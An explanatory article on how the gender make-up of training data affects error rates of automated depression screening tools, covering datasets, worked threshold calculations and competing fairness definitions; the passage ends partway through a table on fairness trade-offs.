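# Gender Fairness in Automated Depression Screening: How the Make-up of the Data Shapes Who Is Missed

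## Depression screening by software and how its errors are counted

Depression screening means checking many people for signs of depression to find those whom a clinician should examine more closely. A positive result is not a diagnosis, which, as the voice-data paper *Method Matters* points out, generally requires a validated questionnaire or an interview with a mental health professional. Researchers and companies now try to screen people with software that estimates from a person's voice, words, face, phone or medical file whether that person is depressed. The software makes mistakes, often at different rates for women and men. One reason is how many women and how many men are in the recordings that developers use, and how many of each are labeled "depressed".

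Interest in automated depression screening comes from the number of cases that doctors miss. Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, report that depression goes undetected in about half of the people who have it in high-income countries and in 80% to 90% in poorer ones. General practitioners correctly identify 47.3% of cases, according to *A multimodal approach to depression diagnosis* (2025), which also notes that the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, recommended in 2023 that doctors screen all adults. Screening is usually done with a questionnaire, which takes staff time. On the insurance calls that Karlin and colleagues studied, case managers spent nearly a fifth of the call reading one out.

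### Depression in women and men

Depression is more common in women. In *Updated trends in the global prevalence and burden of mental disorders, 1990–2023*, GBD 2023 Mental Disorder Collaborators (2026) estimate that 3.4% of females (144 million) and 2.2% of males (92 million) had major depression in 2023. These rates are adjusted for age and count people who were ill within the past month or less. Estimates that cover a whole year are higher, such as a global one from 2013 of 5.8% for females and 3.5% for males. Business Standard reports the World Health Organization's figures for adults as 6.9% of women and 4.6% of men.

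The levels differ with the period and the age range, but the ratio hardly moves. Women have depression 1.5 to 1.7 times as often as men, somewhat short of the "twice as often" that one commonly reads. By the 2023 counts nearly four in ten people with major depression are male, so a tool that overlooked men would overlook a great many patients. (All these figures assume that interviews and questionnaires pick up depression equally well in both genders, which is open to doubt.)

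Researchers use the words "sex" and "gender" loosely. Cho (2026), in *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, defines sex as biological, covering chromosomes, anatomy and hormones, and gender as social, affecting, for instance, whether someone feels able to seek help. Both can matter to a screening tool. Vocal-cord length gives most women a higher-pitched voice, and a man who thinks it weak to log his mood in an app may stop using it and so contribute less data. Most datasets hold a single entry for each person, female or male, so researchers can seldom separate the two. Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of Machine Learning-Based Assessment of Major Depressive Disorder*, label that entry "sex" in one table and "gender" in another. In most of this research "gender" means only that two-valued entry, and non-binary and transgender people are almost entirely absent from the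 evidence.

### What the software takes in

Much of the research uses recorded speech. Depression tends to make people speak more quietly, more slowly and at a flatter pitch, as Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024) report from earlier work in *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*. A program can measure these features directly, or it can pass the raw sound through a neural network already trained on large amounts of other speech and use the network's numerical output. Neither method requires knowing what the person said.

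Pitch and related features also differ between female and male speakers, partly because of anatomy and partly, according to Yang and colleagues, because some speakers adjust their voices towards what listeners expect of a woman or a man. A model that uses pitch to detect depression therefore also receives a good indication of the speaker's gender, even if nobody enters it. Researchers call such a feature a proxy for gender.

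Other systems use the speaker's words, which speech-recognition software transcribes from the recording. A language model, which has learned patterns of wording from large amounts of text, then estimates a depression score from the transcript. Karlin and colleagues combined the two approaches. One network processed the sound of the caller's voice, a language model suited to long conversations processed the transcript, and a weighted sum of the two gave the final score.

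Cameras record facial expressions, and phones record movement, activity and sleep. These signals can mislead, depending on a person's circumstances. A shrinking radius of movement is a standard marker of social withdrawal, but Cho notes that in a woman who looks after relatives it may reflect only the daily round of home, school and errands. Researchers also train models on social media posts and health records. Yang and colleagues describe a model that predicted postpartum depression from the records of some 500,000 women, using their medication, other diagnoses and use of health care. *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages* (2026) uses recordings in which Brazilian speakers described their past week and counted from one to ten.

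### Where the labels come from

Whatever the input, developers start with data from people whose condition they have some way of establishing. They label each example "depressed" or "not depressed", and an algorithm adjusts a model until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. Developers then test the model on people whose data was not used in training, again comparing its output with the labels. Errors in the labels therefore affect both what the model learns and how it scores on the test.

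Most labels come from a questionnaire, very often the PHQ-9 or its shorter version, the PHQ-8. The PHQ-9 asks how often the person has had each of nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks. Answers range from "not at all" (0 points) to "nearly every day" (3 points), so the total runs from 0 to 27. The PHQ-8 has a maximum of 24 because it leaves out the question on suicidal or self-injurious thoughts, which calls for a follow-up that researchers often cannot provide. A total of 5 to 9 counts as mild, 10 to 14 as moderate, and anything higher as moderately severe or severe. The usual cut-off for "depressed" is a score of 10 or more. At that cut-off, the PHQ-9 correctly classifies 88% of the people whom a semi-structured interview identifies as depressed and 85% of the others, according to figures in *Depression increases the risk of contracting genital herpes and genital wart*, a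 paper that uses the questionnaire on US survey data.

The alternative to a questionnaire is a clinical diagnosis, for which an interviewer works through the official criteria. The standard instrument is the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID), which takes far longer than a questionnaire. Bauer and colleagues found that most earlier speech studies had used a questionnaire cut-off, and that the few with clinical interviews had small samples.

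The choice of label can decide whether a tool appears to work. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* (2026) applied one voice model to one set of recordings of pregnant women and compared the results with two questionnaires. The measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen depressed person scores higher than a randomly chosen person without depression; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model reached 0.645 against a modified version of the Edinburgh scale, a questionnaire for the time around childbirth, but only 0.510 against the PHQ-8. The paper's explanation is that the PHQ also counts bodily symptoms, which pregnancy itself can change.

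When a model and the questionnaire disagree, the model is sometimes closer to a therapist's judgement. Karlin and colleagues took 42 calls on which their model and the PHQ-8 differed by two or more severity bands, and had therapists listen to and rate them without knowing either result. The therapists agreed with the model twice as often as with the questionnaire. The sample was small, and a rating one band away still counted as agreement, but the result is a reminder that an "error" in this field is a disagreement with a label, which may itself be wrong.

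### Who uses and sells it

There is little public evidence of routine use. Karlin and colleagues ran the largest real-world test among recent studies. Some of them work for Highmark Health, a US insurer and care provider, and others for Ellipsis Health, which makes the model they tested. They ran the model on 2,007 case-management calls from 2019 to 2023, after masking the part in which the case manager read out the PHQ-9. The test was retrospective, so no case manager had the model's output during a call.

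Kintsugi, a US company, went further towards the market with a tool that analysed 20 seconds of speech during a telehealth visit or care call and prompted the clinician to ask more questions. In November 2025 its chief executive, Grace Chang, told an advisory committee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, that an application for authorisation was on its way, according to the FDA's meeting summary, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). The company has since shut down commercially and released its work as open source, as Chang announced in *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*.

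By the time of that meeting, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of which used generative AI for a mental health condition. The diagnostic aids its officials gave as examples were for ADHD and autism. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page from an app maker, reports that by September 2026 the list had grown to 1,614 devices and still had no generative AI device for a mental health condition. The list could include an older, non-generative depression tool, though the FDA's summary mentions none. Even if a tool were authorised, its error rates for women and men might not be published, since Cho reports that regulators clear digital therapeutics, a related class of product, without requiring any analysis by sex.

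### Counting the errors

The test by Bauer and colleagues illustrates the measures well because it took place in ordinary care and used clinical interviews as labels. The researchers had recordings of 550 phone interviews with 267 people who were in hospital treatment for depression at one of ten German clinics or had recently left it. According to the SCID, the person was depressed at the time in 28% of the recordings. They trained a model to tell these recordings from the rest by the sound of the voice alone, and always tested it on speakers who were not in its training data.

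The speech system flagged 70% of the depressed patients (its *sensitivity*) and correctly cleared 62% of those who were not depressed (its *specificity*). The paper applies these rates to 100 former patients, 30 of whom have become depressed again. The table shows the resulting counts, rounded to whole people, for the speech system and for the PHQ-9 in the same patients.

| | Speech system | PHQ-9 |
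|---|---|---|
| Depressed, flagged | 21 | 20 |
| Depressed, missed | 9 | 10 |
| Not depressed, flagged | 27 | 14 |
| Not depressed, cleared | 43 | 56 |
| **Sensitivity** (share of the 30 depressed who are flagged) | 70% | 66% |
| **Miss rate** (share of the 30 depressed who are missed) | 30% | 34% |
| **False-alarm rate** (share of the 70 others who are flagged) | 38% | 20% |
| **Precision** (share of all flagged who are depressed) | 44% | 59% |
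| **Balanced accuracy** (average of sensitivity and specificity) | 66% | 73% |
| **F1** (harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) | 0.54 | 0.62 |

At the 62% specificity that Bauer and colleagues report, the speech system would give about 27 of the 70 healthy patients a false alarm and flag 48 patients in all. They write that it would flag 42, 21 of them wrongly, but 21 false alarms would require a specificity of 70%. Their figures for the PHQ-9 are right. The correction makes the speech system compare worse with the questionnaire. It misses one fewer depressed patient but raises 13 more false alarms. Adding voice analysis to the PHQ-9 answers left balanced accuracy unchanged at 73%. Bauer and colleagues conclude that such systems are not ready for clinical practice.

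Two features of the study affect how well this result generalizes. All the patients had recently had depression, and many presumably still had some symptoms. This makes the task harder than telling patients from healthy volunteers, and may be why the PHQ-9 also did worse here than usual. On the other hand, the recordings were of an interview about depressive symptoms, in which people who have recovered say "no" more often, and this may have helped the model. Earlier studies had reported balanced accuracies of up to 91%, but Bauer and colleagues cite a case in which one method fell from 91% on laboratory recordings to 72% on speech from the field.

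The table omits plain accuracy, the share of all people whom a test classifies correctly, because a rule that flagged nobody would score higher on it than the speech system. That rule would be right about 70 of the 100 patients, whereas the speech system is right about 64. Balanced accuracy removes this distortion, since the rule that flags nobody scores 50% on it. F1 also removes it, because it does not count people who were correctly cleared.

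Precision depends heavily on how common depression is. At the World Health Organization's figure of 5.7%, 57 of 1,000 adults in the general population would be depressed. With the same error rates, the speech system would flag 40 of them and miss 17. It would also flag about 358 people who are not depressed, so only one in ten of those flagged would have the condition. Precision and F1 measured on one dataset are therefore a poor guide to performance on another with a different share of depressed people.

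Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate also depend on the *threshold*, the score chosen as the cut-off above which a model flags a person. A lower threshold catches more depressed people but raises more false alarms. Because balanced accuracy is an average, two tests can have the same balanced accuracy and make very different errors. In the German data, the PHQ-9 and the Hamilton scale, which an interviewer fills in, both have a balanced accuracy of 73%. At the cut-offs the researchers used, the Hamilton scale would miss 5 of the 30 depressed patients and raise 27 false alarms, while the PHQ-9 would miss 10 and raise 14. Which is better depends on whether a missed case or a needless follow-up does more harm.

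Karlin and colleagues report sensitivity and specificity at the score where the two are equal, and at that point both are 72% for women and 72% for men. Because that score may differ between the groups, a product with one threshold for everybody could still miss a larger share of depressed people of one gender. The uniform results are also odd. All eleven subgroups in the final test, defined by age, sex, type of call and social vulnerability, have the same 72% and the same AUC of 0.81, although the smallest has only 51 people and results for groups that small normally vary. The average error in PHQ-8 points does differ, at 3.95 for women and 4.29 for men.

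Bauer and colleagues found a difference between women and men in a system that uses a single threshold in each test. Sensitivity was 73% for women and 67% for men, so the system would miss 27 of every 100 depressed women and 33 of every 100 depressed men. Specificity was 57% for women and 68% for men, so it would wrongly flag 43 of every 100 women without depression and 32 of every 100 such men. Balanced accuracy barely reflects these differences, at 65% for women and 67% for men. The gap in sensitivity rests on roughly 100 recordings of depressed women and 60 of depressed men, few enough that chance could account for it. The gap in false alarms is wider and rests on more recordings. Bauer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including differences in voice and in how women and men express depression. Another is the make-up of the data. Women were depressed in 31% of their recordings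 and men in 27% of theirs, and the model may have learned from this to flag women more readily.

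## Kinds of imbalance in the data and how each changes the error rates

Researchers often blame gender gaps in depression screening on "imbalanced" data, but they do not all mean the same thing. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*, call women the majority group in a set of interviews with 63 women and 79 men, apparently because most of the depressed speakers are women. Cheong, Kuzucu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Gender Fairness for Mental Health Prediction*, call a set of activity recordings balanced because it has similar amounts of data from women and men, although the depression rate is 50% higher among the men than among the women.

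A dataset can be imbalanced in four ways. *Class imbalance* means it has many more people without depression than with it, or the reverse. *Headcount imbalance* means it has many more people of one gender than of the other. *Depression-rate imbalance* means the share of people labeled depressed differs between women and men. The recordings of one gender can also be shorter or lower in quality than those of the other. Any of these can occur without the rest, and some do little harm to either gender by themselves.

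### What four datasets contain

The most used dataset in this research is DAIC-WOZ, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus. It holds 189 US interviews, labeled by PHQ-8 score, in which people talked to "Ellie", an animated interviewer on a screen. A researcher in another room controlled Ellie, so "WOZ" stands for Wizard of Oz. The interviews are divided into fixed parts for training, validation (where developers tune their settings) and final testing. In *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, Bailey and Plumbley (2020) counted the training and validation interviews by gender and pointed out that earlier users of the dataset had not acknowledged the difference in depression rates between genders. The organizers of a research competition had kept the make-up of the test part hidden, but Hu and colleagues have since reported it.

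The table sets DAIC-WOZ beside three other public datasets.

| Dataset | Unit | Women | Men | Women's data labeled ill | Men's data labeled ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ, training | interviews | 44 | 63 | 17 (39%) | 14 (22%) |
| DAIC-WOZ, validation | interviews | 19 | 16 | 7 (37%) | 5 (31%) |
| DAIC-WOZ, test | interviews | 24 | 23 | 7 (29%) | 7 (30%) |
| D-Vlog | videos | 639 | 322 | 373 (58%) | 182 (57%) |
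| Depresjon | days of activity | 383 | 310 | 131 (34%) | 160 (52%) |
| Psykose (schizophrenia) | days of activity | 291 | 396 | 39 (13%) | 246 (62%) |

The DAIC-WOZ training set has both class imbalance and depression-rate imbalance. Women in it are depressed 1.7 times as often as men, which is close to the worldwide ratio, though both rates are far higher than in the world's population. The test set has no depression-rate imbalance.

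D-Vlog, a collection of YouTube video diaries, has a headcount imbalance but almost no other imbalance in its counts. Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2022), who introduced the dataset in *D-vlog*, connect the fact that women made two-thirds of the depressed vlogs with the higher prevalence of depression in women. But the share of women among the depressed doesn't show how often women are depressed unless we also know their share among everyone else, and women made two-thirds of the other vlogs too. Yoon and colleagues suggest this is because they searched for terms such as "haul vlog" and "get ready with me", which women are more likely to use.

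Depresjon contains wrist-sensor recordings of 55 people in Norway, each of whom wore the sensor for about two weeks. It has nearly equal numbers of women and men, and Cheong and colleagues call it balanced, adding that "dataset bias is absent". But a third of the women are depressed, compared with about half of the men, which is the reverse of the pattern in the population. *Applying machine learning in motor activity time series* (Jakobsen, Garcia-Ceja and colleagues, 2020) lists 10 women and 13 men among the patients, and 20 women and 12 men among the healthy controls. The reversal probably comes from the choice of controls, since 23 of the 32 were hospital employees, according to *Actigraphic registration of motor activity reveals a more structured behavioural pattern* (Berle, Hauge and colleagues, 2010), the study that made the recordings.

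Cheong and colleagues analyzed Psykose, a sister dataset on schizophrenia, alongside the two on depression. They had no gender data for the control days, so they compared 39 days from female patients with 246 from male patients and treated women as the minority. *Classification of Depressive and Schizophrenic Episodes Using Night-Time Motor Activity Signal* (Rodríguez-Ruiz, Galván-Tejada and colleagues, 2022) reports that Psykose and its sister dataset on depression use the same 32 controls, with 252 days from women and 150 from men. When these are included, women supply 42% of all the days. The sixfold imbalance is therefore mostly a difference in illness rates, with patients contributing 13% of the women's days and 62% of the men's.

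The 39 days come from three women, so everything a model learns about schizophrenia in women comes from those three.

### Few depressed people

To see how class imbalance changes the errors, suppose a program reduces each recording to one number, such as the flatness of the voice. That number is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 among people without depression and 1.5 among depressed people. Women and men have the same distributions. The gap of 1.5 is somewhat generous, since average daily activity in Depresjon, one of the measures that Jakobsen and colleagues used, separates patients from controls by about 1.2 standard deviations.

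A model trained to make as few errors as possible flags a person when depression is more likely than not, given the cue. The odds of depression before looking at the cue are p/(1 − p), where p is the share of depressed people in the training data. Seeing a cue value x multiplies these odds by the ratio of the heights of the two bell curves at x, which works out as e^(1.5x − 1.125). The model flags the person when the product exceeds 1. Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the threshold:

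x > 0.75 + ln((1 − p)/p) / 1.5

If half the people in the training data are depressed, the logarithm is zero and the threshold is 0.75, midway between the two averages. At that threshold, the model has a sensitivity of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 23%. In the DAIC-WOZ training set, 31 of 107 people are depressed, so the threshold rises to 1.35, sensitivity falls to 56% and the false-alarm rate falls to 9%. The cue is as informative as before, but the model flags fewer people because the higher threshold raises its accuracy on the training set from 77% to 81%. A model that flagged nobody would be 71% accurate on this set and would miss all 31 depressed people.

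In a representative sample of adults, about 5.7% would be depressed, by the World Health Organization's estimate. The same reasoning then puts the threshold at 2.62, and the model would find only 13% of the depressed people. Developers therefore seek out depressed people well beyond their share of the population, or make the depressed examples count for more in training. Jakobsen and colleagues did the latter with the Depresjon dataset by adding synthetic examples of depressed days. One of their models then found 14 of the 23 patients instead of 10, with no extra false alarms.

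D-Vlog has the opposite imbalance, with 58% of its videos labeled depressed. This favors flagging everyone, and F1 does not guard against that, because a program that flagged every video would have an F1 of 0.73 for the depressed class.

Class imbalance raises the miss rate by the same amount for women and men, as long as depression is equally common and equally easy to detect in both.

### Different depression rates

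If the model is given or can infer each speaker's gender, it can use a separate p for women and for men, and the formula gives two thresholds. In the DAIC-WOZ training set, 17 of 44 women and 14 of 63 men are depressed, which gives thresholds of 1.06 for women and 1.59 for men. A man must therefore sound considerably more depressed than a woman before the model flags him.

The table gives the resulting error rates, assuming the same cue in every row, equally strong in both genders. The rows differ only in the training data and in the gender information the model receives.

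| Training data | Gender | Sensitivity, women | Sensitivity, men | False alarms, women | False alarms, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each gender depressed | known | 77% | 77% | 23% | 23% |
| DAIC-WOZ | no information | 56% | 56% | 9% | 9% |
| DAIC-WOZ | right for 80% of people | 60% | 53% | 11% | 8% |
| DAIC-WOZ | known | 67% | 47% | 14% | 6% |
| D-Vlog | known | 84% | 82% | 30% | 28% |
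| Depresjon | known | 62% | 79% | 12% | 24% |
| Psykose | known | 31% | 86% | 2% | 34% |

On DAIC-WOZ, the model would miss 33 of every 100 depressed women and 53 of every 100 depressed men, although depression shows equally clearly in both. On Depresjon, it would miss more of the women instead, so the direction of the gap depends on who is in the training data. D-Vlog produces almost no gap, even though it has twice as many women as men. By this measure, the dataset that Cheong and colleagues call balanced is much more hazardous than D-Vlog.

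The gap disappears when the model has no information about gender or when both genders have the same depression rate. That rate does not have to be one-half. At 29% for both genders, the thresholds are again equal, which gives the 56% and 9% in the second row.

Leaving gender out of the input is not enough to produce that second row, because pitch and other proxies reveal it. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, set out the mathematics for medical images, and it carries over to speech. By the law of total probability, the chance that a person is ill given the recording is a weighted sum over the groups:

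P(ill | recording) = sum over genders of P(ill | recording, gender) × P(gender | recording)

They call the last term *subgroup separability*. If the recording identifies gender with near certainty, one weight is close to 1 and the other close to 0, and the model can in effect apply one rule to women and another to men. The weights are the same for everybody if the recording contains no information about gender, so the model applies the same rule to everyone. The row for a proxy that is right 80% of the time falls in between, with a sensitivity gap of 7 points instead of 20.

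How easily a model can infer a patient's sex depends on the type of data. Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to predict sex from medical images and reached an AUC of at least 0.98 on chest X-rays but only 0.64 on retinal photographs. To test whether models use such information, they took eleven pairings of a dataset with a patient characteristic. In each, they relabeled a quarter of the sick people in one group as healthy, trained a disease classifier on the corrupted data, and tested it on clean data. When group membership was hard to predict from the image (an AUC below 0.9), neither group lost a significant amount of accuracy, since the corrupted group mostly benefited from the other group's correct labels. As group membership became easier to predict, the corrupted group lost more accuracy and the other group mostly did not, as one would expect if the model had learned separate rules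 for each group.

Voice recordings are probably a strong proxy for gender. Bailey and Plumbley suspected that the mel-spectrogram in particular, a standard picture of how a sound's energy is spread across frequencies over time, reveals gender because it may emphasize pitch and the shape of the vocal tract. Movement data may be a weak proxy. Berle and colleagues found similar activity in the male and female controls, and if that holds for the patients too, the gaps in the Depresjon and Psykose rows would be far smaller in practice. There may still be a subtler pattern that a network could use, even if the averages are similar. Hu and colleagues needed no proxy, since they gave their models the speaker's gender as an input. Before any correction, one of these models flagged women 2.6 times as often as men on the DAIC-WOZ test set, where women and men have equal rates of depression. The calculation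 with known gender gives a ratio of 1.6.

The strength of the cue matters as much as the strength of the proxy. The formula divides the logarithm by the distance between the two bell curves, so the less the voice reveals about depression, the more gender affects the model's prediction. With a distance of 1 instead of 1.5, sensitivity on DAIC-WOZ would be 51% for women and 23% for men. With a distance of 3, it would be 91% and 86%. A better detector would therefore shrink the gap even if the balance of the data stayed the same.

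The German clinic study by Bauer and colleagues, where the depression rates of women and men differed by only four points, offers a rough check on the formula. The study's overall error rates imply a weak cue, with a distance of about 0.83. If the model gave the two classes equal weight overall and could detect gender from the voice, the formula predicts that women's sensitivity will be 8 points higher than men's and their false-alarm rate 9 points higher. The measured differences were 6 and 11 points. With a cue that weak, even a small difference in depression rates is enough to produce a similar gap, though the match doesn't establish the cause.

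On the DAIC-WOZ training set, using gender raises the model's accuracy only from 81.0% to 81.5%, but it creates a 20-point gap in sensitivity between men and women.

The counts alone are not enough to decide whether a model should use gender. Depression is more common in women, and a clinician might reasonably take that into account. In Depresjon the higher rate in men is an accident of recruitment, and a model that relied on it would do worse elsewhere. Jones and Glocker argue that every method for removing or measuring bias rests on assumptions about how the data came about and a judgment about which causes are fair to use. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) makes the same point with biological sex and chest X-rays. The two sexes may have the disease at different rates, doctors may diagnose one sex later, when the disease looks different, or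 hospitals may label the two sexes under different policies. Each of these leads an ordinarily trained classifier to rely on sex, and identifying which one applies requires knowledge of the field.

### More people of one gender

If depression has the same signs in women and men, the ratio of women to men in the data hardly matters by itself. In the one-cue calculation, the numbers of women and men affect the threshold only through the depression rates, so a set with 99% men would yield the same threshold, and the same errors for both genders, as a set with 50%. An unequal headcount does harm only if the signs differ or the smaller group is too small to learn from.

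Suppose a recording can show either, both or neither of two signs, A and B. Sign A appears in 87% of depressed men and 55% of depressed women, and for sign B these rates are swapped. Each sign appears in 13% of men and women without depression. The signs occur independently, half of each gender is depressed, and the model cannot tell men from women.

A model trained on data that is 90% men will flag people who show both signs and clear those who show neither. People who show only sign A make up 36% of the depressed and 11% of the others, so it flags them. People who show only sign B make up 10.35% of the depressed and 11.31% of the others, so it clears them. The best rule for this dataset is therefore to use sign A and ignore sign B. This rule finds 87% of depressed men and 55% of depressed women, with a false-alarm rate of 13% for both. Its accuracy is 87% for men and 71% for women.

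Adding women to the training data would change the rule abruptly. Once women exceed 13% of the data, people who show only B become more common among the depressed than among the others, and the best rule becomes to flag anyone with either sign. Accuracy is then 85% for both genders, a gain of 14 points for women and a loss of 2 for men. Raising the share of women from 15% to 50% changes nothing further. A model that could recognize gender would reach 87% for each by looking at A in men and B in women. A proxy for gender therefore helps when the signs differ, provided the data includes enough women for the model to learn their rule, even though it causes harm when depression rates differ.

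Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, put the matter of "enough" into a formula. They model a group's error as the sum of three terms:

error of group g ≈ σ²/(n_g^p) + τ²/(n^q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, n is the total number from all groups, and δ is the error that more data cannot remove. The exponent p is unrelated to the depression rate above. The constant σ measures how much the group depends on its own data, and τ measures how much it benefits from everyone's. If σ is near zero, the group's own number of examples barely matters. If developers train a separate model for each gender, τ is zero and only the group's own data counts. Bailey and Plumbley report that several teams have split DAIC-WOZ in this way, which leaves the men's model with examples of depression from only 14 men.

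Because of the exponents, each further example from a group reduces error less than the one before. Rolf and colleagues show that, when the constants are the same for all groups, the mix that gives the lowest error for the whole population therefore includes a minority at more than its population share. Men are the minority in D-Vlog, but their 322 videos still form a larger sample than the whole of DAIC-WOZ.

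Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found that the effect of a group's share of the training data varies widely. They further trained models for chest X-rays, skin images and online comments on eleven datasets of equal size, in which a group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether this further training included only older patients or none. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the further training included none from that source. Three common explanations failed to predict which groups would benefit from a larger share: being scarce in the original training data, starting from poor performance, and having a lopsided mix of sick and healthy cases.

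They argue that a group's share of the data matters when the model represents the groups differently among people with the same health status. They prove a limited version of this, for models in which only the last layer is retrained, and find the predicted correlation in their experiments. None of their data concerns depression, but if they are right, the balance of women and men deserves attention in speech data, because women's and men's voices differ widely, whereas it may not matter much in wrist-movement data.

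### Shorter or poorer recordings

A dataset with equal numbers of recordings from women and men can still contain more material from one gender. The videos in D-Vlog differ in length, but the network that Yoon and colleagues trained needs inputs of one length, so they cut long videos and padded short ones with zeros. Cheong and colleagues followed the same procedure, using a length of 596 seconds, the average for the whole set. Women's videos tend to be longer, so this removed the end of 41% of them, compared with 30% of the men's. On this measure women are at a disadvantage, even though they have twice as many videos as men.

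The earlier example of a single cue, with half of each gender depressed, gives a rough estimate of how lost material affects the errors. In the extreme case where all the spread in the cue is measurement noise that averages out over time, halving a recording doubles the variance, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 1.41. At the same threshold of 0.75, sensitivity falls from 77% to 70% and false alarms rise from 23% to 30%. Poor recordings thus increase both kinds of error, whereas differing depression rates raise one and lower the other. The real effect would be smaller, since much of the spread is genuine difference between people.

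Length can also mislead a model directly, because the model can tell how long a short video was from the zeros at its end. Depressed speakers in D-Vlog made longer videos on average (640 seconds against 536), but depressed men averaged 584 seconds and women without depression 588. A model that treated length as a sign of depression and ignored gender would tend to miss depressed men and raise false alarms for women without depression, the opposite of the harm that cutting does to women.

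Similar choices are easy to miss in the processing of other datasets. The DAIC-WOZ interviews last between 7 and 35 minutes, and the well-known depression network that Bailey and Plumbley rebuilt crops every recording to the length of the shortest. That could discard up to four-fifths of the longest interview. Bailey and Plumbley do not report whether women or men talked for longer. Recording length is not a concern in Depresjon, where depressed women, depressed men and controls of both genders all wore the sensor for 12 to 13 days on average.

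### When the test set is skewed too

Developers usually split one collection of data into a training set and a test set, so the test set tends to inherit the imbalance. Overall error is an average of the groups' errors, weighted by each group's share of the test set, as Rolf and colleagues write it. The model from the two-sign example is 87% accurate for men and 71% accurate for women. On a test set that is 90% men, its overall accuracy is 85.4%, which gives no sign of the lower accuracy for women. The fairer rule, which flags either sign, scores 84.9% on the same test set, so a developer who chose by overall accuracy would pick the model that misses nearly half the depressed women. If the test set had equal numbers of women and men, the model would score 79% and the fairer rule 85%.

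The effect of differing depression rates is harder to detect, even with a test set in which the rates are equal. Hu and colleagues write that a model relying on gender would do significantly worse on the DAIC-WOZ test set because women and men are equally often depressed in it, and they therefore consider it a good test of bias. By the one-cue calculation, though, the model that uses gender would score 80.0% there and the one that doesn't 80.7%, a difference of about a third of one interview out of 47. Of the seven depressed women and seven depressed men in the test set, the model that uses gender would miss on average 2.3 women and 3.7 men.

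## What counts as a gender disparity and how to detect one

The model in that last example looks unfair to men, but it also raises more false alarms among women. With only seven depressed people of each gender, the apparent disadvantage to men could easily be chance. Judging whether a model treats women and men unequally therefore depends on which errors one compares and on having enough people to measure them.

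### Six definitions of equal treatment

Most audits use one or more of six definitions. In the formulas, P(flagged | depressed, woman) is the probability that the model flags a depressed woman.

*Statistical parity* holds when the model flags the same share of women as of men:

P(flagged | woman) = P(flagged | man)

Flagging equal percentages of men and women does not ensure that depressed men are detected, because this criterion ignores whether the people flagged are labelled depressed. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a model could pick out the right people in one group and people at random in the other, and still pass if the percentages match. This can easily happen when the training data has few examples from one group. They also point out that a perfect model fails if the condition is more common in one group. Global estimates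 for 2013 put the share of people depressed in a given year at 5.8% of women and 3.5% of men, so a perfect test would flag women at about 1.7 times the rate of men.

*Equal opportunity* is the condition that Hardt and colleagues proposed instead:

P(flagged | depressed, woman) = P(flagged | depressed, man)

A depressed man then has the same chance of a positive result as a depressed woman. People without depression do not enter into it. *Equalised odds* adds a matching condition for them:

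P(flagged | not depressed, woman) = P(flagged | not depressed, man)

A model that flags everybody or nobody meets both conditions, just as a perfect model does, so an audit has to report the rates themselves as well as the gap between them.

*Equal precision*, which Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls predictive parity, starts from the result instead of the illness:

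P(depressed | flagged, woman) = P(depressed | flagged, man)

A clinician can then give a positive result the same weight for a man as for a woman. But the calculation leaves out depressed men whom the model missed.

*Calibration* concerns the score before anyone applies a threshold. For every score s:

P(depressed | score s, woman) = P(depressed | score s, man)

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a stricter version of calibration, in which the share of people who have the condition must also match the score. In depression screening, 20% of the women and 20% of the men with a score of 20% would have to be depressed. Calibration matters most when a clinician sees the score itself and there is no fixed threshold, a situation that *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes as neglected. If a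 model's scores run too low for men, a man whose real risk is 30% may get a score of 20%, and the clinician will worry too little.

*Equal accuracy* is the simplest definition and the least useful here:

P(correct result | woman) = P(correct result | man)

Suppose a model never flagged men, and flagged women with a sensitivity of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 23%. Its accuracy would be 96.5% for men and 77% for women. By that measure it would work far better for men, although it would miss every depressed man.

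### Why an imperfect test cannot meet all of them

The conflict follows from counting people. Take N people, of whom a share p are depressed. The model correctly flags N × p × sensitivity of them. If its precision is 20%, every 20 correct flags come with 80 false alarms, so the number of false alarms is the number of correct flags times (1 − precision)/precision. Dividing by the N × (1 − p) people without depression gives an identity that Chouldechova uses:

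false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × sensitivity

If p, the share of people with depression, differs between women and men, sensitivity, the false-alarm rate and precision cannot all be the same for both.

The table shows the size of the effect at the 2013 depression rates. It uses the same voice cue as the earlier calculations. Within each gender, the cue's average differs by 1.5 standard deviations between depressed and non-depressed people.

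| How the model flags people | Gender | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Precision | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off on the cue | Women | 77% | 23% | 17% | 26% |
| | Men | 77% | 23% | 11% | 25% |
| Men's cut-off raised until precision is equal | Women | 77% | 23% | 17% | 26% |
| | Men | 59% | 10% | 17% | 12% |
| Calibrated score, everyone at 10% risk or more | Women | 64% | 13% | 24% | 16% |
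| | Men | 50% | 7% | 21% | 8% |

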